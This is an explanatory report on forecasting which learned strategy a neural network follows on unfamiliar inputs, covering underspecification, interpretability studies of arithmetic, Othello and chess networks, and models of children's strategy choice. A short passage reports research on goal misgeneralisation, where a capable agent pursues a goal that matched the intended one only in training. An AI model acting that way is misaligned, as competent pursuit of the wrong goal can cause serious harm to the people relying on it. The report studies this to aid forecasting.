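# Predicting which learned strategy a neural network will follow on unfamiliar inputs

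## What it means for a network to hold several strategies

Several rules can fit the examples a neural network learns from. These rules give the same answers on the training data but different answers elsewhere, and one network can contain parts of several of them. Researchers in machine learning and AI safety try to predict which rule will control the output on an unfamiliar input. They care most about inputs that nobody can safely test in advance, such as a real opportunity for an AI system to do serious harm. Psychologists study a related question about people, who also have more than one method for many tasks and switch between them.

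### What training settles and what it leaves open

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. The largest networks have trillions of them. The function consists of layers, and each layer does something simple: it multiplies its inputs by weights, adds a constant, and puts each result through a fixed nonlinear function, for instance one that replaces negative numbers with zero. At the start the weights are random and the outputs are worthless. Training needs examples with known right answers and a loss, which is a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from those answers. The usual training method, gradient descent, repeats one small step many times:

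θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

Here θ stands for all the weights together, L for the loss, ∇L for its slope and η for the step size. Each step adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss, and the weights stay fixed once training stops. The trained network will accept any input of the right format, even one unlike any of the training examples.

The difficulty starts because no one writes down a rule for the task. Suppose a depot trains a small network to send parcels down one of two chutes. Round parcels roll, so they belong in chute A, and square parcels belong in chute B. Every round parcel in the training data is red and every square one is blue. After training, the network correctly sorts these parcels and a fresh batch from the same suppliers. It then has to sort a red square parcel, which has the color of one group and the shape of the other.

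The parcel goes to chute B if the network sorts by shape and to chute A if it sorts by colour. Both rules have a perfect record so far, so the depot cannot use that record to predict the chute.

A *strategy* is a rule or procedure that turns some features of an input into an answer or an action. A *heuristic* is a simple strategy that is right on many inputs but not all, such as "red means chute A" in the depot. An input is *in-distribution* if it comes from the same range of cases as the training data, and *out-of-distribution* if it comes from outside that range. The red square is out-of-distribution because the combination is new, even though the training data included many red parcels and many square ones. It is also a *conflict input*, an input on which two candidate strategies give different answers, so the answer shows which one the network is following. Many unfamiliar inputs are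 not conflict inputs. A blue square parcel of twice the usual size is also out-of-distribution, but its shape and colour still indicate the same chute, so its route would not show which of them the network relies on.

The fresh batch from the same suppliers was a normal machine learning test, much like checking a trained network on data held back from training. No test set drawn from the training distribution can distinguish two mechanisms that agree on that distribution, as Levine (2026) explains in *Math for AI Safety*, a survey that invites mathematicians into the field. There are also many possible mechanisms. A two-layer network with 2n + d weights can fit any labelling of n points with d coordinates each. For 1,000 different parcels, each described by one number for colour and one for shape, that comes to 2,002 weights, enough to reproduce any assignment of those parcels to the chutes.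 According to Levine, a large network has astronomically many weight settings that fit its examples perfectly and disagree wildly everywhere else.

Machine-learning researchers call this condition underspecification. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) traces it partly to network size, because the learning problem has no unique solution when a network has more weights than data points. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) proposes measuring it by counting the ways to fit the data that lead to different out-of-distribution predictions. The more such ways there are, the more the outcome depends on arbitrary or chance elements of training.

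Each training run still ends in one particular function, so something must favour that function over the others. This is called *inductive bias*. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), lists among its sources the optimiser (the exact variant of gradient descent), the network's architecture, the order of the training material and the way the system splits text into units. In the depot, the bias might come from the camera, if it records colour as a large number and shape as a small one.

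### How strategies share control

A network may hold both the shape and colour strategies, which this report has so far treated as alternatives. If it does, a forecast also depends on how the two combine.

One arrangement is *gating*: for each input, one strategy takes control and the rest have no effect. A gated sorter might go by colour in good light and by shape in poor light. The other basic arrangement is *summing*, in which every strategy contributes a number and the total decides. A single formula covers both:

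score(x) = Σₖ wₖ(x) sₖ(x)

Here x is the input, sₖ(x) is the vote of strategy k, and wₖ(x) is how much that vote counts on this input. (The w's are not the network's own weights.) A positive score means chute B, and a negative score means chute A. In pure gating, wₖ(x) is 1 for one strategy and 0 for all the others, and which strategy gets the 1 depends on x. In pure summing, the w's are the same for every input. A network can also mix the two, so that several strategies contribute at once and their shares change from input to input.

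Suppose the sorter adds the two votes at full weight. For the red square, the shape vote is +2 and the colour vote is −1.5, so the score is +0.5 and the parcel goes to chute B, the correct one. The next parcel is also a square but a more vivid red, which makes the colour vote −2.5. The score is now −0.5, and the same network sends the parcel to chute A. An inspector who had seen only the duller parcel would have wrongly reported that the network sorts by shape. In a gated sorter with shape in control, the more vivid red would have made no difference. In a mixed sorter, where dim light halves the weight of the colour vote, the vivid parcel would score 2 − 0.5 × 2.5 = +0.75 in dim light and go to chute B.

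The summed case also shows exactly what the training data fail to pin down. Write a for the size of the shape vote and b for the size of the colour vote. On a blue square both votes are positive and the score is a + b. On a red round parcel both are negative and the score is −(a + b). On a red square they oppose each other, and the score is a − b. Three possible sorters look like this:

| Sorter | a (shape) | b (colour) | Blue square | Red round | Red square |
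|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape only | 3.5 | 0 | +3.5 | −3.5 | +3.5 (chute B) |
| Colour only | 0 | 3.5 | +3.5 | −3.5 | −3.5 (chute A) |
| Both | 2 | 1.5 | +3.5 | −3.5 | +0.5 (chute B) |

The logistic loss, a common choice for two-way sorting, is ln(1 + e^−3.5), or about 0.03 per training parcel, for all three. The red square's route depends only on whether a is larger than b, which the loss does not determine because it depends only on a + b.

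Psychologists make the same distinction between gating and summing. Herzog and von Helversen (2018), in *Strategy Selection Versus Strategy Blending*, contrast accounts in which a person shifts between strategies with those in which the person blends the outputs of several into one response. The two can be hard to tell apart from a person's answers. Seitz, Albrecht and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying similarity- and rule-based processes in quantitative judgments*, use a model in which a person's estimate is α times the answer from similarity to remembered cases, plus 1 − α times the answer from a rule. Here α can be either the share of similarity in every judgment or the probability that the person uses similarity alone on a given occasion. If similarity gives 10, the rule gives 20 and α is one half, a person who blends answers 15 every time, while a person who selects answers 10 half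 the time and 20 the other half. Both average 15, so someone who records only averages can't tell whether to expect 15 as the next answer, or else 10 or 20.

Without further tests, looking inside a network may not show which strategy it follows. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a toy example of a network that translates English into Spanish and must mark a doctor as male or female. In the imagined training data, every doctor is male and every male is a doctor. An investigator finds a neuron (one unit of a layer) that makes the network choose the masculine form. The neuron may respond to doctors, in which case the network infers sex from profession, or it may respond to males, which would be unobjectionable. The two readings are equivalent on the training data. A neuron in the parcel sorter that responds to every red round parcel is ambiguous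 in the same way, and resolving the ambiguity requires a parcel that is red or round, but not both.

### Three kinds of forecast

In machine learning, "prediction" usually means a network's own output, such as a label or the next word. Lee and colleagues distinguish this from prediction in the scientific sense, which is a testable expectation about what the network will do. "Forecast" here always has the scientific sense. People may forecast a network's behaviour for quite different purposes, and evidence that serves one purpose can be useless for another.

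The narrowest forecast is about one trained network and one input, such as which chute the sorter will choose for a particular red square. The forecaster can examine the network, run it on other inputs where its strategies give different answers, and estimate how strongly each strategy affects the output. If the network adds the strategies' contributions together, the forecaster has to get the size of each contribution right as well as its direction.

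A developer may instead want to predict what a training recipe will produce before anyone runs it, when there is only a plan for the data, the architecture and the training method. The forecast will often be a probability, because training has chance elements such as the starting weights, which are set by a number called the random seed. Suppose the depot trained 100 sorters that differed only in their seeds, and 70 of them sorted by colour. Then 70% is a reasonable forecast that sorter 101 will do the same. Once sorter 101 has been trained and has sorted a few red squares, those results are a better basis for predicting what it will do. *Developmental Cognitive Interpretability*, a research agenda from 2026, aims to forecast the results of training pipelines that nobody has yet tried. It makes some strong assumptions, including that a few interpretable quantities, such as goals or preferences,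 can summarise out-of-distribution behaviour, and that facts about the training are enough to predict those quantities.

Then there is the question of how often a behaviour will occur across a whole range of use. This depends on the network and also on the traffic. A sorter that goes by colour does no harm in a depot that never handles red squares, and a great deal in one that handles them all day. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, treat the question for language models, the networks that write text. Such a model usually samples its output at random, so each query has some probability p of drawing out a given behaviour. Over n queries, with one output each, the chance of seeing the behaviour at least once is

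1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

If every p is one in 10,000, a test with 100 queries has about a 1% chance of showing the behaviour, and a deployment with 100,000 queries has a 99.995% chance. In practice the probabilities are uneven and a few queries account for much of the risk, so Jones and colleagues use the most dangerous queries in a test set to estimate how dangerous the worst queries in a larger set would be. They assume that the test queries and the later ones come from the same distribution, so their method doesn't address the parcel problem, which involves a new kind of input. A trial run without any red squares would give it nothing to extrapolate from.

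### Losing competence and following the wrong strategy

On an unfamiliar input, a network can fail by no longer behaving sensibly or by competently following the wrong strategy. Counting errors doesn't distinguish the two. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) draws this distinction for agents, which are networks that take actions and learn from a numerical reward. In a *capability generalisation failure*, the agent does nothing sensible in the new setting. In *goal misgeneralisation*, it still acts capably but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. The paper's formal definition of goal misgeneralisation requires that the agent earn little of the intended reward and that its behaviour fit a model of goal-directed agents better than a model of policies with no goal.

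Suppose the depot sends 100 red square parcels and 100 blue round ones past its sorter. A network that cannot cope with new combinations might misplace about half of them. One that sorts by colour will misplace all 200, as reliably as it placed the training parcels. Although the second network makes more mistakes, its results give a forecaster a good idea of what will happen to the next red square. The two failures are rarely so easy to distinguish in real cases. Langosco and colleagues note that they are hard to tell apart outside reinforcement learning, where there is no separate reward to compare with the behaviour.

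They also argue that the competent failure may be more dangerous, because an incompetent agent causes accidents, whereas a capable agent with the wrong goal can use its abilities to bring about arbitrarily bad outcomes. This argument has little force for a parcel sorter, which makes only one choice, but much more for a system that plans, acts over many steps and works around obstacles.

### Why the question is open

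Researchers can usually explain a failure once they have seen it. UK AISI complains that most current explanations of out-of-distribution failures in language models are post hoc stories such as "the model latched onto a brittle shortcut", and that a quantitative theory should have made it possible to predict these failures. Schmidt Sciences, which funds research in the area, describes systems that appear aligned in-distribution but whose learned goals fail when conditions change. Levine says the extrapolation that gradient descent selects is "something we observe after the fact rather than predict".

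Levine also turns the complaint into a mathematical problem. The problem reduces a video game that Langosco and colleagues used in their experiments to a single line with a coin on it. In training, the coin sits at the right-hand end, except in a fraction ε of episodes, where its position is random. When the coin is at the end, "move right" and "go to the coin" prescribe the same actions. A two-layer network learns to imitate perfect play. The task is to find the probability, over random starting weights, that the trained network will move right in a situation where the coin is elsewhere. The answer should be a formula in ε, the width of the network (the number of units in its middle layer) and the way the input is encoded as numbers. A theorem already gives the answer for linear policies, the simplest kind. In September 2026, Levine listed the problem as open for networks of finite width,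 even at a width of two, for every value of ε, including zero.

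## Studies that take trained networks apart

Levine's problem is to find a formula that works before anyone trains the network. Once a network exists, researchers can also inspect every weight and intermediate number inside it. In the field of mechanistic interpretability, researchers use this access to try to work out what procedure a network carries out. They have found both loose collections of small rules and something close to planning.

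### Patching, ablation and probes

Most of the networks in these studies are transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer divides its input into tokens, which may be words, numbers or the squares of a chessboard, and keeps a long list of numbers for each one. In each layer, attention heads copy information from one token's list to another's, and then a block of neurons called an MLP (multilayer perceptron) updates each list separately. At the end, the network gives each possible output a score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. An activation is the value a neuron or head produces for a given input.

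*Activation patching* is a transplant between two runs of the same network. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, use it to find the parts of language models that do arithmetic. To test a component's role in "226 − 68 =", which has the answer 158, they first run an unrelated prompt such as "21 + 17 =" and store the component's activation. Then they run the subtraction and swap the stored value in at that one place. If the answer depends on the component, 158 should become less probable or 38 more probable. They measure the effect as

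E = ½ [ (P\*(38) − P(38)) / P(38) + (P(158) − P\*(158)) / P\*(158) ]

where P is a probability before the swap and P\* the same probability after it. Suppose the swap cuts the probability of 158 from 0.8 to 0.4 and raises that of 38 from 0.01 to 0.03. The two terms are then 2 and 1, and E is 1.5. A component with no role scores zero.

*Ablation* neutralises a component by setting its activation to zero or to its average over many prompts. Researchers can also reverse the test and ablate everything except a suspected circuit. Nikankin and colleagues express the result as faithfulness:

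F = (circuit only − everything ablated) / (whole network − everything ablated)

Each term is the correct answer's logit divided by the highest logit. A score of 1 means the circuit alone does as well as the whole network.

A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train to read some fact from a network's activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network may not use it, and may have done little computation to produce it. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) raises the second problem for a network that plays the board game Othello, in which discs change colour during play. Some of the board can be predicted from the list of moves without working out any colour changes, so only probe accuracy above that baseline is evidence that the network tracks them. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) reports that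 in a small Llama model fine-tuned on arithmetic, a probe could read the last digit of each number being added, but the last digit of the sum was almost absent. The model had no rule-like procedure that extended addition beyond its training range.

### Arithmetic as a bag of heuristics

Nikankin and colleagues examined four language models: Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. None had special training in arithmetic. The prompts combined two whole numbers with one of the four basic operators, and each answer was a single token. The figures below are for Llama3-8B unless another model is named.

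The arithmetic circuit had an average faithfulness of 0.96 across the four operators. A few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the final token, the equals sign. From layer 16 of 32 onwards, the MLPs at that position build the answer, and a probe can read it reliably only there. About 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) are enough for this stage.

Nikankin and colleagues then plotted each important neuron's activation for every pair of numbers. Many of the plots had simple shapes. One neuron in layer 24 is active on subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of the numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to a remainder, a pattern of digits or two equal numbers. The prompt "226 − 68 =" activates several such neurons. Each slightly raises the logit of 158, and their combined effect makes 158 the answer. Nikankin and colleagues call this mechanism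 a *bag of heuristics*. It is a case of summing with a very large number of small contributions.

A made-up bag of three heuristics shows how rules this crude can produce an exact answer. Each gives one point to every number that fits it:

| Candidate | Between 150 and 180 | Ends in 8 | Remainder 2 after division by 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 158 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 168 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
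| 188 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 152 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Only 158 fits all three rules, and no single rule is enough to identify it. If the range neuron does not activate on this prompt, 158 drops to 2 points and ties with 188.

To check that real neurons work like this, Nikankin and colleagues classified 91% of the top 3,200 neurons for each operator by type of heuristic. The criterion was fairly loose, since a neuron counted if the heuristic fitted about 60% of the prompts that activated it most. The types were also limited to heuristics that people had thought of, as the paper acknowledges. Ablation gives stronger evidence. When the researchers silenced all the neurons of one type, accuracy on the prompts that the heuristic covers fell by 29 percentage points on average, from 95%. Accuracy on other prompts fell less. The drop was not larger partly because other heuristics still supported the right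 answer, and partly because some neurons had never responded to all the prompts they should have covered.

The most useful result for forecasting comes from Nikankin and colleagues' comparison of 50 prompts that the model answered correctly with 50 that it got wrong. On average, the wrong ones had more associated heuristic neurons, but those neurons' summed push towards the correct answer was slightly smaller. Listing the model's heuristics would therefore not have predicted its errors. A forecaster would need more than the summed push as well, because the output also depends on how strongly the same neurons push towards rival answers.

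Models that use the same type of mechanism can differ widely in accuracy. All four models rely on heuristic neurons, but their average accuracy on problems with numbers up to 300 ranges from 37% for GPT-J to 95% for Llama3-8B.

### Where the arithmetic finding stands now

Later work has found more organisation among these neurons. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) identify separate groups for the units, tens and hundreds digits. They ran 347 + 231 = 578 and replaced the units group's activations with those from 261 + 512 = 773. The model answered 573, changing only the last digit. In Llama3-8B, such swaps produced exactly the intended combination of digits in 51% of additions for the units digit, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. The rates for Llama3-70B were about half as high. The main tests used only sums without carrying, where the digits are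 independent, but Baeumel and colleagues report that sums with carrying use the same mechanisms.

Baeumel and colleagues present this as evidence of structure beyond heuristics, but the two accounts are compatible. A neuron that responds to results ending in 8 is a heuristic neuron in the first account and could belong to the units group in the second. They also cite work on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku that found one pathway for the rough size of a sum and another for its last digit. These pathways closely resemble the first two columns of the table above.

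*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) tests whether the same neurons handle the same sum in different forms. The study compared bare sums, Python code and word problems in three Llama models, and found a compact set of neurons that served all three forms. Yet Llama-3-8B solved 97% of multiplications in code and only 65% in words. The researchers took problems that the model got right in one form and wrong in another, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the failed additions and subtractions and 80 to 85% of the multiplications. They conclude that the failures come from the state of a shared circuit, not from the use of a different one. However, the successful run had already solved the same sum, so the copied activations may simply have carried over its answer,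 which makes the repair weaker evidence for this conclusion. The shared neurons were present in both runs, so their presence does not guarantee a correct answer. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (de Varda, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) tests directly whether overlap between circuits can predict success on a new form.

*Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) describes the literature as divided between heuristics and more structured mechanisms, with no unified account so far. The heuristic view has also spread to other tasks. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) studies comparisons such as whether 3 metres is more than 250 centimetres. It scores several candidate explanations, including the correct rule, by how well each predicts the model's behaviour. This is closer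 to forecasting than sorting neurons into types is, because an explanation can make wrong predictions.

The models in the neuron-level arithmetic studies date from 2024 or earlier and had to answer without writing out any steps. The results may not carry over to a newer model that works through a sum in text or uses a calculator.

### Othello and its local rules

A legal move in Othello traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. Othello-GPT is a transformer with eight layers and 25 million parameters that learned to predict legal moves from lists of moves in random games, without ever seeing a board. *How High Is 0.6?* reports that its top prediction is legal in 99.94% of positions. The figure falls to 98.67% just after a player has had to pass, which the list of moves doesn't record.

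Probes can read the state of each square from the network's activations, and editing those activations changes its predictions to match the edited board. In an interim analysis published in 2024, researchers found evidence that the network uses many separate pattern detectors rather than a compact program that keeps a board and updates it. They examined neurons in three of the later layers that each respond to patterns for a single move. Among these neurons, they found an almost perfect detector for 75.2% of the 1,036 disc patterns that can make a move legal. Silencing such neurons in the middle layers usually made the corresponding move a little less probable. Silencing them in the last layer made the move more probable, by 15% on average, so these neurons lower the probability of legal moves. The training games consisted of random moves, which rewards equal probabilities for all legal moves,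 and the last layer may be reducing probabilities that are too high.

The rules that update the board are just as local. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes one from the earlier analysis. If a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, a neuron shifts B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". The rule is sometimes wrong, and later layers then correct the error. The 2024 researchers concluded that the network was probably a bag of independent heuristics, though they could not rule out a compact algorithm running alongside them.

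A short Othello program takes the finished board after move 20 and applies move 21 to it, but this algorithm may not suit a transformer. In a transformer, information from earlier tokens only moves up through the layers. If the board after move 20 is complete at layer 5, only layers 6 and above can use it when the network processes move 21, yet the board after move 21 also has to be complete at layer 5. The network therefore can't compute each board from the finished previous one, and must work from partial information. If this argument is right, the bag of rules partly reflects what eight layers without a loop can do, and it is weak evidence about systems that write out intermediate steps and read them back.

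Singh and colleagues automated the search for rules by fitting a decision tree, a short chain of yes-or-no questions about the board, to predict each neuron's activation. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation for 913 of 2,048 neurons. The researchers then silenced the neurons tied to one pattern. For squares outside the centre, the move's probability fell below a hundredth of its original value in 7.7% of positions with that pattern, compared with 0.76% of positions where a different pattern made the same move legal. This tenfold difference shows that the network uses the rules. But the probability did not fall that far in most positions with the pattern, so Singh and colleagues infer that other mechanisms also support the move.

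Zhang (2026), in *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, studied a six-by-six version of the game and broke the activity of each MLP into simpler features. Simple rules about the board matched 58.1% of features almost perfectly in the first layer, but only 1.8% in the last. The rules therefore describe the network least well near the output, where the competing contributions are combined. Zhang attributes much of the unexplained remainder to board properties missing from the list used to build the rules.

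### Several rule sets in one network

Othello-GPT learned one game. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained similar networks on equal mixtures of two games with different rules, so each network contains two known strategies. Some move sequences are legal in both games but lead to different boards, so they work as conflict inputs.

In one mixture the second game was NoMidFlip, in which only the two outermost trapped discs change colour. The network kept one shared representation of the board instead of building a separate player for each game. The directions that encoded a square differed between the games mainly where the two sets of rules were likely to give different results for it. A small circuit determined which rules applied. An MLP in layer 4 marked the squares where the results differed, one attention head in layer 5 passed the signal on, and the MLP in layer 5 used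 it.

The researchers tested this circuit on lists of moves that were legal in both games. Of the probability the network gave to next moves that were legal in only one game, 48% went to standard Othello. Pushing the circuit's activations one way raised that share to 68%, and pushing them the other way cut it to 1%. Ablating the circuit, which decides between the two strategies, would barely change the result of an ordinary accuracy test. The network still put 96.4% of its probability on valid moves, down from 99.9%, though the probability on moves legal only in the wrong game rose about a hundredfold, from 0.0001 to 0.0115.

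The other mixture worked differently. In DelFlank, trapped discs disappear and a player may move next to any disc of their own, so there are far more possible games. A list of moves that fits both games soon becomes strong evidence for standard Othello. To see why, suppose that players choose at random among 10 legal moves per turn in standard Othello and 20 in DelFlank. Any particular list of n moves is then 2ⁿ times as likely in standard Othello, and with equal numbers of games in training

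P(DelFlank | moves) = 1 / (1 + 2ⁿ)

This is 3% after five moves and 0.02% after twelve. In the real data, Chawla and colleagues expected about 19,500 of 20 million DelFlank games to be ambiguous at move 5, about 19 at move 10, and at most one beyond move 12.

On those very rare inputs, the network settled on standard Othello early, and its representation of the DelFlank board degraded. A probe for the DelFlank board was right on about 67% of squares, compared with 99% for a probe of the standard board. Steering in layer 5, which had worked for NoMidFlip, had no effect. Steering in layers 2 and 3 shifted the predictions towards DelFlank moves and partly restored the representation of the DelFlank board.

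The two mixtures resemble the mixed and gated arrangements of the parcel sorter, and they differ because of how often the training data left the choice of game open. Here a forecaster could have predicted the winner from the training frequencies alone, because the researchers had written both sets of rules and knew the exact mixture. They tested only pairs of games in equal proportions, with one size of network.

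### Look-ahead in chess, and what overrides it

Some networks learn more than a collection of heuristics. Small networks trained on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock, have learned a recognisable algorithm, and there is evidence of planning in networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. The best-studied large example is the network in Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess engine that normally combines it with a search through possible continuations. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, removed the search and asked whether the network alone considers future moves.

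The researchers selected 22,500 chess puzzles that Leela solves and a weaker version of it does not. They made a small change to each board that altered Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network, so that patching between the two boards would pick out more than shallow heuristics. The important information was on the square the player would move to after the opponent's reply. Patching that square in layer 10 reduced the correct move's log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential of the unrelated squares reduced the log odds by an average of 0.55. A probe also predicted that future move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy of the network.

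These puzzles were unusually hard, and Jenner and colleagues do not claim that Leela looks ahead in every position. They also do not know how it combines look-ahead with simple heuristics. A follow-up, *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025), could not determine whether the behaviour is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching. That distinction may matter less for a forecast than how far the behaviour extends to unfamiliar positions, which the follow-up leaves for future work.

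Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, studied what happens when look-ahead and habit disagree. They read off the move that Leela would choose if it stopped after each layer. In thousands of puzzles, the winning move ranked first in a middle layer but not in the final one. Nearly half of these puzzles were forced checkmates. Jenner and colleagues' tests gave similar results on these puzzles, with somewhat smaller effects, so look-ahead was still working. But 87% of the puzzles involved a sacrifice, and in about two-thirds of them Leela played a quiet move instead.

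Sandmann and colleagues suspected that Leela was getting some puzzles wrong because of a learned preference for safe play, which grows stronger in the late layers. When they adjusted the activations in layer 13 so that the opponent's threats counted for less, Leela solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had been getting wrong. The training objective was not at fault, since the search that generates Leela's training targets put 93% of its weight on the winning move in these positions. Such positions had probably never come up in training, and the preference for safety, which is sensible in most games, carried over to them.

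This case shows a limit on what anyone can predict from a circuit. Researchers had found the right algorithm, look-ahead, in Leela and shown that it affects the output, but a forecast based on it would still have been wrong on all of these puzzles. A forecast that the preference for safety always wins would also fail, because look-ahead prevails in the puzzles that Leela solves. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same adjustment led Leela to solve 519 that it had missed and miss 129 that it had solved. Sandmann and colleagues do not know how the late layers implement the preference, so they cannot work out from the weights which strategy will win in a new position and have to run the network on it.

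## How children choose among strategies, problem by problem

Psychologists who study children's arithmetic have long faced the same problem that Sandmann and colleagues met in Leela. A child may know several ways to add 3 and 6, and the psychologist wants to know which one the child will use. Psychologists can't observe the child's mechanism directly, but they can watch the child work, time the answers and ask questions. They have used these records to build *strategy-choice models*, which give the probability that a child will use each strategy on a given problem.

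### What averaged solution times concealed

For about fifteen years, most researchers accepted that first and second graders always add small numbers by starting at the larger number and counting up by the smaller one, so 3 + 6 becomes "6, 7, 8, 9". Solution time should then rise in a straight line with the smaller number, and it did, in Europe and North America, and in standard and special education.

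*Transitions in Strategy Choices* (Siegler, 1988) describes a study that timed children and also asked them how they had solved each problem. The averaged times fitted the straight line as before, yet the children reported counting up on only 36% of trials. They described five strategies, and most children used at least three. When Siegler sorted the times by reported strategy, the smaller number in the problem explained 86% of the variance in solution times on counting-up trials, more than in the data as a whole. It explained less than 40% on trials with any other reported strategy.

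A mixture of strategies can produce a misleading average. Suppose a child is adding two numbers, the smaller of which is m. On a third of trials the child counts up, which takes 2 + 3m seconds, and on the rest the child remembers the answer, which takes 2 seconds. The average time is 2 + m seconds, which rises in a straight line with m. When m is 4, the average is 6 seconds, but each trial takes either 14 seconds or 2.

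Rahman and Shrager (2025), in *A Small Math Model*, credit Siegler's work with overturning the idea that children's thinking advances in stages. Its replacement, *overlapping waves theory*, holds that a child has several strategies at any age, and that development mostly changes how often the child uses each one. New strategies spread slowly as older ones fade, so they coexist for a long time. Children also do not settle on one efficient method as they get older. Lemaire and Brun, in *Age-Related Changes in Children's Strategies for Solving Two-Digit Addition Problems*, found nine strategies among third and fifth graders for sums such as 34 + 68, and individual fifth graders used more of them than individual third graders did.

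In the parcel sorter's terms, this is gating with some randomness, because the same problem may go to a different strategy next time.

### How the 1988 model works

Siegler built a computer simulation of how children choose among three strategies for addition: retrieving the answer from memory, counting from one, and counting up from the larger number.

The simulation stores links between each problem and possible answers, including wrong ones. The problem 5 + 3 has links to 8 but also to 6, 7 and 9. Some problems have one dominant link: for 2 + 1, the answer 3 holds 0.80 of the total strength. For a harder problem such as 3 + 5, several answers share the strength and none stands out. The simulation also keeps a record of each strategy's speed and accuracy, both on all problems and on each particular problem. These records determine the strategy's strength, S, and the probability of choosing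 strategy k is its share of the total:

P(k) = Sₖ / Σⱼ Sⱼ

If the simulation chooses a counting strategy, it counts and states the result. If it chooses retrieval, it draws an answer at random, with probability proportional to the strength of the answer's link to the problem. It states that answer only if the link is stronger than a threshold, the *confidence criterion*. Otherwise it chooses a strategy again, and continues until it has an answer. With a criterion of 0.5, an attempt to retrieve 2 + 1 would succeed 80% of the time. On a problem whose links are all weaker than 0.5, retrieval would always fail, and the simulation would have to count.

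Each time a child states an answer to a problem, the link between the two gets stronger. Accurate counting therefore gradually makes it possible to retrieve the answer from memory, which is faster and eventually replaces counting. Children who count accurately make this switch sooner. Counting mistakes also strengthen links to wrong answers. Children who multiply 8 × 4 by repeated addition sometimes add one 4 too few or too many and get 28 or 36, and these are also common errors when children answer from memory.

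The same records can lead to different choices on different problems. Counting up takes one count on 9 + 1 and five on 5 + 5, while counting from one takes ten on either problem. However, young children count more slowly and make more errors when they start from an arbitrary number instead of one. Kindergarteners and first graders more often count up on 9 + 1 and more often count from one on 5 + 5, and so did the simulation.

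A strategy the child has just invented has no record, so the formula would give it no chance of being chosen. Siegler therefore gave new strategies temporary "novelty points", which disappear as experience with the strategy accumulates. If the existing strategies' strengths add up to 10, a new strategy with 2 novelty points is chosen 2/12, or 17%, of the time.

### What the models predict for a new problem

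The 1988 model has no record for a problem the child has never met, so it uses only each strategy's general record. It therefore makes the same forecast for every new problem, whether 24 + 3 or 13 + 14.

The Adaptive Strategy Choice Model (ASCM), which Siegler and Christopher Shipley published in 1995, adds a record for problems that share a feature. Siegler (2006), in *From Unconscious to Conscious Insights*, describes it and its two successors. An invented example shows what the extra record does. The new problem is 24 + 3, and the feature is a large difference between the two numbers:

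| Strategy | General strength | Forecast from general record | Feature strength | Sum | Forecast with feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieve | 2 | 20% | 1 | 3 | 14% |
| Count all | 5 | 50% | 2 | 7 | 32% |
| Count up | 3 | 30% | 9 | 12 | 55% |

The general record makes counting from one more likely than counting up, while the feature record makes counting up the most likely choice. These percentages apply to a single draw. If the child has no stored answer to 24 + 3, each attempt at retrieval fails and leads to another draw, until the child draws a counting strategy. The chance that this strategy is counting up is 3/8 (37.5%) with the general record and 12/19 (63%) with the feature.

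Adding the strengths is a simplification. Lieder and Griffiths (2017), in *Strategy Selection as Rational Metareasoning*, describe ASCM's successor, SCADS, as multiplying each strategy's general strength by its feature strength and choosing the strategy with the highest product. Here the products are 2, 10 and 27, so the choice is still counting up. But if counting up had a feature strength of 3.5 instead of 9, counting all would have the higher sum (7 against 6.5) and counting up the higher product (10.5 against 10). Two forecasters with the same records could therefore predict different strategies for a new problem if one added the strengths and the other multiplied them.

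SCADS also invents strategies. It removes redundant steps from procedures it has used, and rejects any new strategy that fails to count both numbers. Shrager and Siegler's 1998 paper *SCADS* lists eight parallels with children's behaviour. One is that both the model and children at first use a newly discovered strategy on few other problems, and use it more widely after meeting problems that are hard to solve any other way. So a child who has a better method won't necessarily use it on the next unfamiliar problem.

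In these models, someone has to decide which features count. The latest version, SCADS\*, learns this for itself. For each strategy and feature it compares two proportions:

d = P(unusually good result | feature present) − P(unusually good result | feature absent)

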